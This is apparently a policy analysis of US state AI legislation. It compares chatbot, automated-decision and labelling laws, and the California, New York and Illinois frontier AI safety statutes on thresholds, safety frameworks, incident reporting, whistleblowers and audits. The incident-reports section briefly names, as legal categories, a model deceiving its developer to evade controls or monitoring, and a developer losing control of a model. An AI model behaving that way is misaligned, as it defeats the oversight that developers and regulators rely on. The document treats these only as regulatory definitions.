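Brennen also suspected that federal pressure had reduced the number of states passing AI laws, but he found no simple pattern in which states passed them and which didn't. By July 2026, 61 percent of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, as had 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. The amount of federal broadband money that the order threatened to withhold from each state did not explain which states passed laws either. The order exempted child safety laws and some others from its call for preemption, so it may have steered legislators toward chatbots and away from frontier models.

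The premise that many states would pass frontier AI laws has been wrong so far, even with Connecticut included. After three years of attempts, only three of the fifty states have passed one. That may change, since Fiefia's bill is due to return and the Los Angeles Times reported that similar legislation was likely to spread. The laws also reach further than the number of states suggests, because California, New York and Illinois make up a large part of the US AI market. Whether three laws are enough to bear out Perault's warning about a "handful" of states depends on how much they differ.

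### Chatbots

The patchwork warning was much more accurate for companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. California and New York passed laws on them in 2025. In the first half of 2026, by Brennen's count, legislators introduced more than 100 such bills and enacted 14. Eight of the new laws came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control.

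Most of the new chatbot laws build on the California and New York ones. They make companies warn users that the chatbot is not human and deal with risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. They differ in which chatbots they cover, what other requirements they set and who can enforce them.

State chatbot laws differ in what they cover. California's companion chatbot law exempts customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants. Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots embedded in other platforms with no exemption, according to Engine. Maine's 2025 law applies to any chatbot a business uses in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it was a person. A retailer's customer service bot would therefore be exempt from California's law but could fall under Maine's.

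Oregon requires chatbot operators to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours, and California has a similar rule. Connecticut bars companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the company has programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage their child's use. Brennen found that Republican-backed bills were more likely to include stronger requirements for age checks and parental supervision.

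Oregon lets individuals enforce its law by suing. Tennessee went much further, according to Engine, which lobbies for the affected companies and has reason to describe the law at its harshest. Engine says the law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. Individuals could claim $150,000 in damages, and courts could order a company to shut down or retrain the model. In the same session, Tennessee passed another law that only ordered a study of chatbot regulation.

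A company could handle some of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. It could tell all users that they are talking to a machine and remind all minors to take breaks, and no state would object. But if Engine's description of the Tennessee law is accurate, a developer could not comply with its training ban by adding a notice for Tennessee users, because the ban applies to how the developer builds the model. This is close to Frazier's worry that one state's rule could determine what people in every other state can use.

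### Colorado's law and automated decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. It would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care, run risk management programs and carry out impact assessments. In the summer of 2025, the legislature postponed its start to June 30, 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law, the Justice Department joined the case, and a court paused enforcement.

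On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled on the merits, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 189. The new law takes effect in January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it. It requires companies to tell people when AI influences a decision about them in areas such as employment, education, housing and banking. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes preemption, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

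Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act requires less of companies but applies more widely. Goodwin points out that it covers "automated decision-making technology", a wider range of software than the old law's "artificial intelligence". It applies whenever the technology plays more than a minimal role in a decision, while some states' laws apply only when the technology is a substantial factor. An employer that had concluded the 2024 act did not cover its screening software would have to check again.

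Colorado's experience therefore supports the complaint that state laws keep changing, since companies had two years to prepare for duties that never applied. It gives less support to the prediction that other states will copy one state's demanding law. All of the dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025, according to NYU CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025). Virginia's bill came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, and in 2026 the state settled for a study of independent verification. The main exception is New York, where the Senate passed a Colorado-style bill with independent audits and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026.

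As the broad bills failed, legislators turned to narrower rules on particular decisions, and these do vary:

- In hiring, New York City requires bias audits of automated tools. Connecticut requires employers to tell employees and applicants that they are interacting with AI. Illinois restricts AI-driven hiring decisions through its Human Rights Act.
- In health insurance, Texas bars the agents who review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision. Nebraska bars them from using AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary. Brennen counted at least six more state laws on insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026.

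An insurer could probably satisfy the rules in Texas and Nebraska by having a qualified person decide every denial. A national employer has a harder job, because audits and notices are separate requirements and meeting one does not meet the other. In August 2026, Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) told companies that their AI governance programs must account for "50 different regulatory frameworks". The law firm sells compliance advice, and fifty is an exaggeration because some states have few such rules. But the advice makes much more sense for employers and health companies, its main audience, than for frontier developers.

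### Content labels

States are also adopting rules to help people recognize AI-generated images, video and sound. Connecticut, Washington and Utah require AI developers to embed data in digital content that shows users whether AI created or altered it. California requires watermarks and a verification tool from developers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. From 2027, California will also bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required hidden labels.

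These laws have the same purpose, and one label may satisfy several states if they accept the same technical format. But a startup that is exempt from California's watermarking rule because it has fewer than a million users still has to check whether the other states exempt it too.

CCIA's main objection to labelling laws is that watermarks are easy to remove and hard to apply to text or audio, not that the laws differ among states. If CCIA is right, a national labelling law would have the same weakness.

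### Age checks and limits on personal data

State laws often differ in coverage and duties, but contradictions between them are harder to find. Wagener predicted that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws". He did not identify two provisions that a company could not obey together. Schruers came closer with his example of age verification rules that clash with limits on personal data. Keith's account of the panel names no statute and leaves unclear whether the two duties come from the same state.

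Measures in Michigan and Utah show how such a problem might arise. Michigan's SB 760, which passed the state Senate in April 2026, would require chatbot providers to verify users' ages and limit what they offer to children. According to MultiState's summary, Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, bars providers from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or anything users type in. Suppose a company offers a therapy chatbot in both states and pays an outside firm to check ages. Michigan's bill would require the check, but passing information from the chatbot to that firm might violate Utah's law.

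The company could still obey both states. It could check ages itself, use the outside firm only for Michigan users, or keep the age check separate from the chatbot so that the firm never sees a conversation. Each option costs money. The second also requires the company to know where its users are, which may mean collecting more data about them.

A limit on keeping data is often easier to meet than a limit on sharing it. A company can check an identity document, record only that the user is an adult and delete the document. This won't work if one state requires the company to keep the document as proof and another requires it to delete it. Even then, the company could follow each state's rule for that state's residents, unless both rules applied to the same user, such as a Michigan resident staying in Utah.

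If a state requires a company to verify a user's age and another law covering the same user forbids every reliable way of doing so, the company cannot comply with both. If one legislature wrote both rules, it can fix its own mistake, so preemption is not the only remedy. Congress could make the same mistake in a national law. Schruers's example describes a plausible and possibly expensive problem, but it does not identify two actual provisions that conflict, so it does not show that companies face a contradiction.

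Differing state laws can still burden companies. Schruers warned that inconsistent requirements would weigh most on smaller businesses and might lead some services to leave certain states. This warning is more plausible for chatbots than for frontier models, because a small company can offer a chatbot built on someone else's model and still have to comply with a dozen states' rules.

### Why one count cannot stand in for the other

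In 2026, state rules on frontier models converged while rules on chatbots diverged. Engine, which wants a single national framework, acknowledged that frontier rules had coalesced around a template, but described the chatbot rules as a "thicket" of overlapping duties that differ in every state. A count of all AI laws shows neither trend because it combines both sets of rules with laws on deepfake crimes and study groups.

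A large change in frontier regulation could also barely affect the total. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won full control of six more states in the November 2026 elections. If all six passed frontier laws in 2027, the number of states with one would triple to nine, and the first premise would look much stronger. But six more laws would raise an annual total of about 150 by only 4 percent. Conversely, the similarity of the three existing frontier laws doesn't help a startup find out whether its chatbot is legal in Georgia, Oregon and Tennessee, because those three laws apply only to frontier developers.

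## The California, New York and Illinois laws compared

The second premise of the patchwork argument, that state frontier laws will differ in substance, is almost entirely wrong about who and what the three enacted laws cover, and partly right about what they require developers to do. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the rewritten RAISE Act in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same thresholds, define catastrophic risk the same way and require the same main documents. They differ on deadlines, whistleblower provisions, registration and, most of all, an annual audit that only Illinois requires.

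Published summaries of these differences are unreliable. Davis Wright Tremaine lists Illinois's internal whistleblower process and its ban on local AI rules as distinctive, but SB 53 has both. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), gives 15 days as Illinois's usual deadline for reporting an incident, but the enacted text allows only 72 hours. CSIS is right that the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. An early version of the bill did, so a summary of that version would list a protection that New York never enacted.

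The table below compares the statutes themselves.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Identical |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Identical |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Identical |
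| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics, from 2028 | Different in detail |
| Transparency report | By the time of release | By the time of release | By the time of release, with machine-readable summaries | Different in detail |
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds | Same four | Same four | Identical |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Different in detail |
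| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Identical |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes | Absent in New York |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Different in detail |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Identical |
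| Private lawsuits | By whistleblowers only | None under the act | None under the act | Different in detail |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Different in detail |
| Registration and fees | None | Every two years, plus a share of costs | Every year, plus a share of costs | Absent in California |
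| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Absent in California and New York |
| Ban on local frontier rules | Yes | None | Yes | Absent in New York |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Different in detail |

### Definitions

The definition of catastrophic risk shows how close the wording is. Each statute sets a minimum number of people killed or seriously injured, or a minimum amount of property damage:

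- California: "more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars ($1,000,000,000)"
- New York: "more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars"
- Illinois: "more than 50 people or more than $1,000,000,000"

The three states' definitions differ only in how the numbers are written, and their exceptions are the same. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could easily find elsewhere, from lawful activity by the federal government, or from harm that the model did not materially contribute to. In all three states, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

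A few differences in wording could matter in unusual cases. For example, under the California and New York laws, giving a model to outsiders does not count as "deploying" it if the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it. Illinois also exempts sharing a model mainly for research. A developer that shared a new model with a university for general research might therefore have to publish a transparency report in California and New York but not in Illinois.

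California and New York also expressly cover a developer that intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold. The Illinois law doesn't mention intent, though it covers anyone who starts training a frontier model. If a developer abandoned a training run halfway, its status would be clearer in California than in Illinois.

New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It exempts Empire AI, a public research consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The exemption probably has little effect for now, because few universities could afford the computing a frontier model needs.

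### How many developers the thresholds reach

Estimates of how many companies the laws cover range from two to five. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen others fell between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that the laws would in practice cover those three models and their two developers.

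This is almost certainly too low. All three models came out in the first seven months of 2025, so the list had no frontier model from the ten months before CSIS consulted it, when several companies released much more capable systems. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and Epoch AI can list a model only if it has enough evidence for an estimate. The statutes also count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may be even harder for outsiders to measure than that of the original training run.

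The higher estimate comes from MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, which names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers that the RAISE Act would cover. It describes the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The 2026 rewrite replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, which all five companies pass easily because it includes their affiliates' revenue.

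The change does matter for a startup that spends a billion dollars on training before it has anything to sell. Under the June 2025 version, it would have been a large developer. Under all three enacted laws, it has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. Every frontier developer, even one with no revenue, must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. CSIS's account of the thresholds leaves out these lighter duties.

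From 2027, New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers registered with the state, so outsiders will have less need to guess which companies these are.

### Safety frameworks

All three laws require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers the same ten topics, listed in the same order. The developer has to explain how it uses national and international standards, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reduces that risk. It must also describe how it reviews these judgments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The other topics are outside assessments, updates to the framework, protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters learned in training), incident response, internal governance and the risks of internal use.

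None of the statutes sets a maximum level of risk. Each developer writes its own standards, and the state can penalize it for failing to follow them. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules give developers some reason to promise little, although the public could see that a framework was weak.

New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's and Illinois's require them to describe how they "approach" it. A developer that wrote a vague paragraph on each topic would have a better defense in California than in New York. New York's new AI office, which can write regulations, and the courts may decide how much detail is enough.

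Illinois's requirement that large developers have a framework takes effect a year after the rest of its law. During 2027, these developers will have to publish summaries of risk assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires the same developers to have one.

### Transparency reports and internal risk summaries

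A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on those uses, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

Large frontier developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Only Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

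Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including models never released to the public. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer chooses that schedule and informs the state, while in New York the state office must agree to it. Illinois's text includes both a schedule specified by the developer and the agency's agreement, and it is unclear whether the agency can refuse.

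### Incident reports

The four kinds of critical safety incident are the same in each state. Three involve actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.

The fourth can occur without injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

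These definitions are so narrow that a foreign government could steal a frontier model's weights without triggering a report in any of the three states, as long as the theft injured nobody.

The laws differ most in how quickly a developer must report an incident. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The different starting points may widen the gap. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that then spent a week investigating to be sure would miss the deadline. New York's text refers to a reasonable belief "or" a "determination" that an incident has occurred, without making clear which one starts the 72 hours.

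All three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's longer deadline therefore applies to incidents where the danger has passed or is less immediate.

The reports are exempt from public records requests. Each state will publish anonymized information about incidents once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

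### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month on the investigation and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on general whistleblower laws.

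California's protection is stronger in two ways. First, employees can sue, and a court can order the company to pay their legal fees if they win. Second, once an employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois allows no private lawsuits under its frontier law, but the legislature amended the state's older Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who in good faith reports a violation of the frontier law, so employees may have a remedy under that act.

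California's whistleblower protection also covers more models than the matching provision in Illinois, which covers only frontier models. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 refers to foundation models, whereas the rest of the law refers to frontier models. A safety employee in California is therefore protected when warning about a smaller model that poses a catastrophic risk, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

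New York's rewritten act has no whistleblower section. It leaves rights under existing law intact, so New York's general employment laws may still help an employee. CSIS called removing the protection a missed opportunity, since whistleblower rules impose little burden and can give early warning of safety problems.

### Penalties and enforcement

The attorney general in each state can seek civil penalties from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, misses an incident report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. New York's maximum penalties are a tenth of those in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

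All three penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law in each state, but the attorney general could not fine it under these clauses. The danger from an incident does not depend on the developer's revenue, though the legislatures may have wanted to spare small companies.

New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their frontier laws, and California allows only the attorney general to seek its law's civil penalties. Someone harmed by a frontier model therefore cannot claim compensation under any of the three laws, though laws on negligence or defective products may still apply.

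If SB 53 strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, the contract prevails. The New York and Illinois laws don't have this exception.

### Registration, fees and rulemaking

New York and Illinois go beyond California by making large frontier developers register. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the program's running costs. The statement lists the company's offices in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it in the past five years. Either state can charge a developer $1,000 for each day its statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information.

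This is a filing requirement. The agency does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and nothing in the registration sections lets it reject a company on those grounds. The paperwork is light for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The fees are harder to predict because the state divides its costs among perhaps five companies. If five developers equally split the cost of an office with a $5 million annual budget, for example, each would pay $1 million a year.

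New York's office also has the broadest power to add rules. It can write regulations to carry out the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about the aftermath of an incident. California and Illinois give their agencies narrower tasks. The duties under New York's law could therefore grow without a vote in the legislature, which could make the three laws diverge more than most of their current differences in wording do.

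### The Illinois audit

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

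Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois does not license AI auditors, but it requires them to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The statute does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether, for example, a firm could audit a developer that also buys its consulting services. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract may also have a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed.

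The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and truthful statements. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to find out whether it did. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a set threshold. The auditor would look for evidence that the developer ran the tests and added any required safeguards.

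The auditor does not have to repeat the tests or decide whether the threshold was sensible. A developer could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The audit also leaves out the separate sections on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, although the framework must cover incident response.

An audit of this kind differs from a third-party evaluation, in which outsiders test the model itself. All three laws leave third-party evaluations voluntary but require large developers to disclose the extent to which they used them. CSIS discusses Illinois's audit under the heading of third-party evaluations, which makes the audit look more like a model test than it is.

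The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying. These limits could slow an audit, but they address an objection to showing outsiders sensitive information about a frontier model.

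The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out;
- the methods and information that the auditor used;
- the people involved and how the auditor managed conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

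The state's access to the full report is less certain. The audit section gives the attorney general and the agency access to a report "with redactions". But another section exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected the state to obtain some. If officials see only what the company chooses not to redact, the audit will depend heavily on the auditor's independence.

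If an audit finds a problem, the public learns about it and the attorney general may gain evidence for a penalty, but the audit does not stop the developer from releasing or running the model. A developer that does not get an audit faces the same maximum penalties as for other violations.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. There is some reason to want verification. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Disclosure rules can reveal that a company reports no tests, but an audit can also reveal that it skipped tests it had promised.

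There may not be enough qualified auditors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to use outside evaluators unless they cannot find suitable experts. Illinois has no such exception. An auditing firm needs expertise in frontier models and no financial ties to the developer, which may rule out many of the people who know the technology best.

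### How audits left two bills and stayed in the third

New York was the first to drop its audit requirement. The original RAISE bill required the use of outside reviewers, a provision that met fierce opposition, according to CSIS. The provision was already gone from the version that Phillips-Robins and Singer compared with other states' bills in July 2025.

CSIS reports that California legislators added the audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. The floor analysis, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), dates the amendments that created the final act to September 5. If those amendments removed the duty, it was in the bill for about two months. Opponents had objected to it, although it would not have taken effect for more than four years.

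Illinois legislators proposed more than one frontier AI bill in the same session. On February 3, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced an earlier bill, SB 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It included the familiar framework and incident reports, and would have set up a group to plan ILCompute, a public computing cluster like the one California had planned. Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed duties for both frontier developers and chatbot companies. Its official synopsis includes third-party audits of large frontier developers.

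The final law kept the audit but dropped ILCompute. It passed as SB 315, a bill that had been before the legislature since January 2025. On May 19, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text with a new version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Senate adopted four floor amendments and passed the bill on May 21, and the General Assembly gave final approval on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

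CSIS concluded from these changes that states had no clear agreement on outside checks, and warned that Michigan might drop its audit too. Three legislatures considered an audit for the same small group of companies and only one kept it, which supports CSIS's conclusion.

### Agreement on what to govern, disagreement on how

CSIS's main finding was that governments agree on how to govern frontier models but not on what the rules should cover. It compared nine documents: the three laws, California's vetoed SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the EU's code of practice, voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine called for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk, but they differed on which companies, models, risks and harms to cover.

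The three enacted laws almost entirely agree on whom they regulate and at what thresholds. SB 1047 would have regulated the operators of large computing clusters, but the three laws place their duties on developers. Illinois adds standards for auditors, though its penalties apply to the developer. California, New York and Illinois also share the same two thresholds, while the EU's stricter duties begin at 10^25 operations and its AI Office can add smaller models. Michigan's bill would cover a model that cost as little as $5 million in computing if its developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous year.

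The three state laws also cover the same risks, which are limited to weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, and loss of control, and they use the same minimum harm. The EU's code also includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and its definition of a serious incident extends to environmental harm and disruption of critical infrastructure. CSIS noted that New York had adopted California's thresholds and added loss of control in its 2026 rewrite, so its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the state laws match one another.

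The states still disagree about how to govern. They all require the framework and the reports, but they differ on whether an outsider must check compliance, whether whistleblowers need special protection, how quickly developers should report incidents to the state, and whether developers should register and pay for their own supervision. CSIS's headline is therefore nearly the opposite of what is true of the enacted laws.

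This comparison excludes the bills most likely to differ. CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals had failed while moderate ones had become law. If Michigan passed its current bill, state laws would again differ on which models they cover. The three matching laws are good evidence of the rules developers face now, but weaker evidence of what fifty legislatures would do. The laws may match because the states copied one another or because they responded to the same pressures.

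John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, emphasized that all three laws base oversight on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey called mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument for the shared template, which lets developers revise their own methods. It does not settle whether Illinois was right to add an audit, which also leaves those methods to the developer but costs more than publishing a document.

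Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws are converging. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model emerging among the states, while Levi and colleagues call the Illinois law part of an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. They differ partly because the second description covers AI laws of every kind. For frontier laws alone, the first is more accurate, because the three statutes impose mostly the same requirements.

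The second premise still holds in a limited form. An annual audit, registration, a 72-hour deadline and an internal whistleblower channel all change what a developer has to do, but only the audit adds a major new process. So far, the states have produced one largely shared set of rules, with a substantial addition in Illinois, rather than the fifty different sets that critics predicted.

States could still interpret the same wording differently. Three attorneys general will decide what counts as a "material" risk or a "reasonable" schedule, and courts in the three states may disagree with them or with each other. Any such differences have had no time to appear, because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

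## Whether other states copied California

California, New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for a safety framework in the same order, which would not happen by chance. New York took most of its wording from California, and Illinois almost certainly drew on both. The reasons for the copying are less clear. Lobbyists, governors and advocacy groups all pushed for a common approach at different times, and the law the other states copied was milder than the ones some legislators had wanted.

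### The California effect

The California effect is the spread of a California rule beyond the state's borders. The political scientist David Vogel used the term in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, which challenged the popular belief that economic competition makes governments weaken their rules. His best-known example was car emissions. California has led on emission standards since the early 1970s, and other states later tightened theirs to match. Carmakers needed California's customers and saved money by building to one standard instead of two.

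Federal law also helped California's car standards spread. The Clean Air Act lets California set its own standards for new cars with federal permission, and since 1977 it has let other states adopt California's standards but not write their own. A state that wants tougher rules than the federal ones must therefore adopt California's. No federal law limits the states' choices on frontier AI in this way, so the agreement among the three frontier laws needs another explanation.

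Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied Vogel's idea to the European Union and called the result the Brussels effect, as Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, explained. A later version of the argument, Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction's rules must meet to spread through markets:

- **Market size.** Companies cannot afford to stop selling there.
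- **Regulatory capacity.** The government has institutions that can write and enforce rules.
- **Stringent standards.** The government is willing to set stricter rules than others do.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers usually stay where they are, while capital can leave.
- **Non-divisibility.** Companies cannot keep different standards for different markets, because the law or the technology prevents it or because it costs too much.

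Bradford distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the de facto form, companies follow the strict rule everywhere, even though other governments have not changed their laws. In the de jure form, other governments enact the rule themselves. She argues that the first often helps bring about the second, because exporters that already bear the cost of a strict foreign rule lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors that do not export.

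SB 53 meets some of these conditions better than others. No frontier developer is likely to give up the California market. The duties fall on the developer, so moving a training run to a data center in another state would not remove them. A published safety framework is also hard to limit to California, since people in every state can read it.

But New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Bradford predicts that "the more stringent regulator prevails", which implies that if both bills had become law as written, developers would have followed New York's rules in California. Instead, New York's law became more like California's.

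Frontier developers also lacked the usual reason for companies to lobby other states to copy a California law. A carmaker that sells in California may want its local rivals elsewhere to face the same costs. Frontier developers offer their models nationally, so a New York law would be unlikely to cover a competitor that California's did not. They had a different reason to want New York to copy California, which was to prevent a tougher law there.

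Even for environmental rules, the California effect is less general than the car example suggests. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied the cost of reducing pollution in each state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role" for California. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* supports Vogel's theory for cars, with evidence from developing countries that export vehicles and parts to countries with stricter emission standards. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, which introduces ten essays on globalization and regulation, reports a mix of stricter standards and continued differences between countries.

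### Who expected other states to follow

When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office called it "a model for the nation to follow". This was more an invitation than a forecast. In the same announcement, Newsom called California a national leader and Senator Wiener called it a global one, but neither predicted which states would copy the law. In a discussion of AI laws of every kind, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested more cautiously that other states "may look to" California's AI legislation as they wrote their own.

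Earlier online discussions of California and AI concentrated on whether companies would apply California's rules elsewhere. One analyst put the chance of this at about 80 percent if the state regulated training data through privacy law. Another participant suggested that the rules could spread through legislatures, because California had more to gain from AI than any other state and its decision to regulate the industry would be an unusually credible sign that regulation was needed. A skeptic replied that other states might simply attribute the decision to California's Democratic politics.

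By December 2025, part of the technology industry also hoped that other states would copy California. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, wanted New York to align the RAISE Act with SB 53. If the two states had similar frameworks, she said, "then we've just created a national standard" (City & State, *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025).

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

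Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Senator Gounardes, initially demanded that developers have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who point out risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that amendments removed the third-party review and the whistleblower protections before the legislature passed the bill. Bores's office believed that New York's labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

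The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a $100 million spending test similar to the one in California's SB 1047, which never became law. New York's legislators had therefore probably borrowed from California once already.

The RAISE Act also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the sponsors wanted to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly used this technique. SB 53 contained neither this provision nor the RAISE Act's ban on unsafe releases.

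Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act. She often agreed to sign a bill only with a chapter amendment, and changed about one in seven of the bills she received, more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState (2025).

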